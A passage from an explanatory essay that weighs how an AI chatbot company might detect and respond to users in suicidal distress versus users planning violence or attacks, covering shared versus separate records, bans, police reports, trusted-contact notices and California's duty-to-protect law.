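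Appeals can correct a mistaken ban, at least for someone willto wait. They help much less when the company has mistakenly reported someone to the police, because it can't take back what it said. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for a report than for a ban, although the illustration above treated both errors as equally harmful.

### Sharing records, or only detection

A company that wants to protect distressed users and stop attackers could keep one *shared record* of each user's warning signs, whatever the danger. This might help in the case of the man who lost his job. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning violence, suicidal talk after a dismissal multiplies the odds by 20, and asking when a former manager leaves the office multiplies them by 50. With either clue alone, the probability is 0.5% or less, below the 1% that the earlier table required for review by a person. If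 the clues are independent, together they raise it to about 9%, which is high enough for a review but too low for a police report.

The drawback is that the student's note about suicidal thoughts would be stored in the same file as evidence for bans, and police could request it. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government requests that it discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It received 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These numbers are small, but a larger record would reveal more about each person.

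With *separate records*, the company could promise never to treat notes about distress as grounds for a ban, and could delete them sooner than notes about suspected attacks. A suicidal crisis may pass within days, while an attacker can wait for months, so a single expiry date would either keep the student's notes too long or delete the intruder's too soon. But the company would miss the man who lost his job, because neither file would contain both clues. Even with the promise, a court could order the company to hand over either file.

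Under *shared detection*, the same software looks for every kind of danger, but the response depends on the kind of danger and the strength of the evidence. OpenAI currently handles suicide and violence in much this way. Its October safeguards add steps, such as pausing an account, between a supportive message and a permanent ban. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

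A supportive response can be appropriate even for a potential offender. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, as well as tools for detecting abusive images and support for police investigators.

Shared detection still depends on the company correctly telling distressed users from attackers. If the student asks about a poison instead of a painkiller, she might trigger a filter designed to stop chemical weapons, and a system that treated her as an attacker could ban her when she most needed help. Users also can't see how the company's responses to the two groups differ. If news reports convince them that ChatGPT reports users' dark thoughts to the police, they may hide suicidal thoughts even if the company would never report those.

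Whether to examine two dangers together probably depends on how closely they are related. It makes sense for suicide and violence, because suicidal thoughts can be useful evidence about violence. But they are almost no help in judging whether someone is writing an exploit or redesigning a virus, so adding distress notes to cyber or biology records would expose vulnerable people for little benefit.

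A one-way rule could deal with the student's question about poison. Evidence of distress could lead the company to respond more gently to a chemistry or cyber alarm, but could never count towards a ban. An attacker might pretend to be suicidal to exploit this, but he would gain little if the filter still withheld the dangerous answer and a person reviewed the account before the company decided what to do.

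### People who are both suicidal and dangerous

Some people who need protection are also a danger to others. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* describes a ChatGPT user who believed that his elderly mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. He may have seen himself as the victim, so he might have described his fears openly without presenting them as a plan.

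For someone like him, a calm answer that withholds details about weapons reduces both risks. A ban is more doubtful because it stops the chatbot from reinforcing his delusion but also from directing him to help, and the company can no longer monitor him unless it can link his next account to the banned one. A police visit might save his mother, but it might also confirm his belief that people are conspiring against him.

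California has tried to give therapists room for this kind of judgement. Since 2013 its law has required them to protect a potential victim but not necessarily to issue a warning, according to *No duty to warn in California* (2014). A therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can choose another form of protection. However, therapists who warn both the victim and the police gain immunity from lawsuits, which gives them a reason to prefer a warning. An AI company afraid of being sued would have a similar incentive to call the police too often.

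OpenAI's April rules make no exception for users who are also suicidal, so someone who mentions hurting another person can lose the privacy that OpenAI gives to people who talk only about hurting themselves. That is reasonable when the threat is credible, but a new mother frightened by unwanted thoughts of harming her baby may have no wish to act on them. If she fears that a chatbot will report her, she may not tell it about these thoughts and may never be advised to see a doctor.

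OpenAI's trusted contact notices, a middle option between a supportive message and a police report, alert a friend or relative to possible self-harm but don't include a transcript. If a man with similar delusions had named his mother as his contact, she would learn that he might hurt himself, but not that he thought she was poisoning him.
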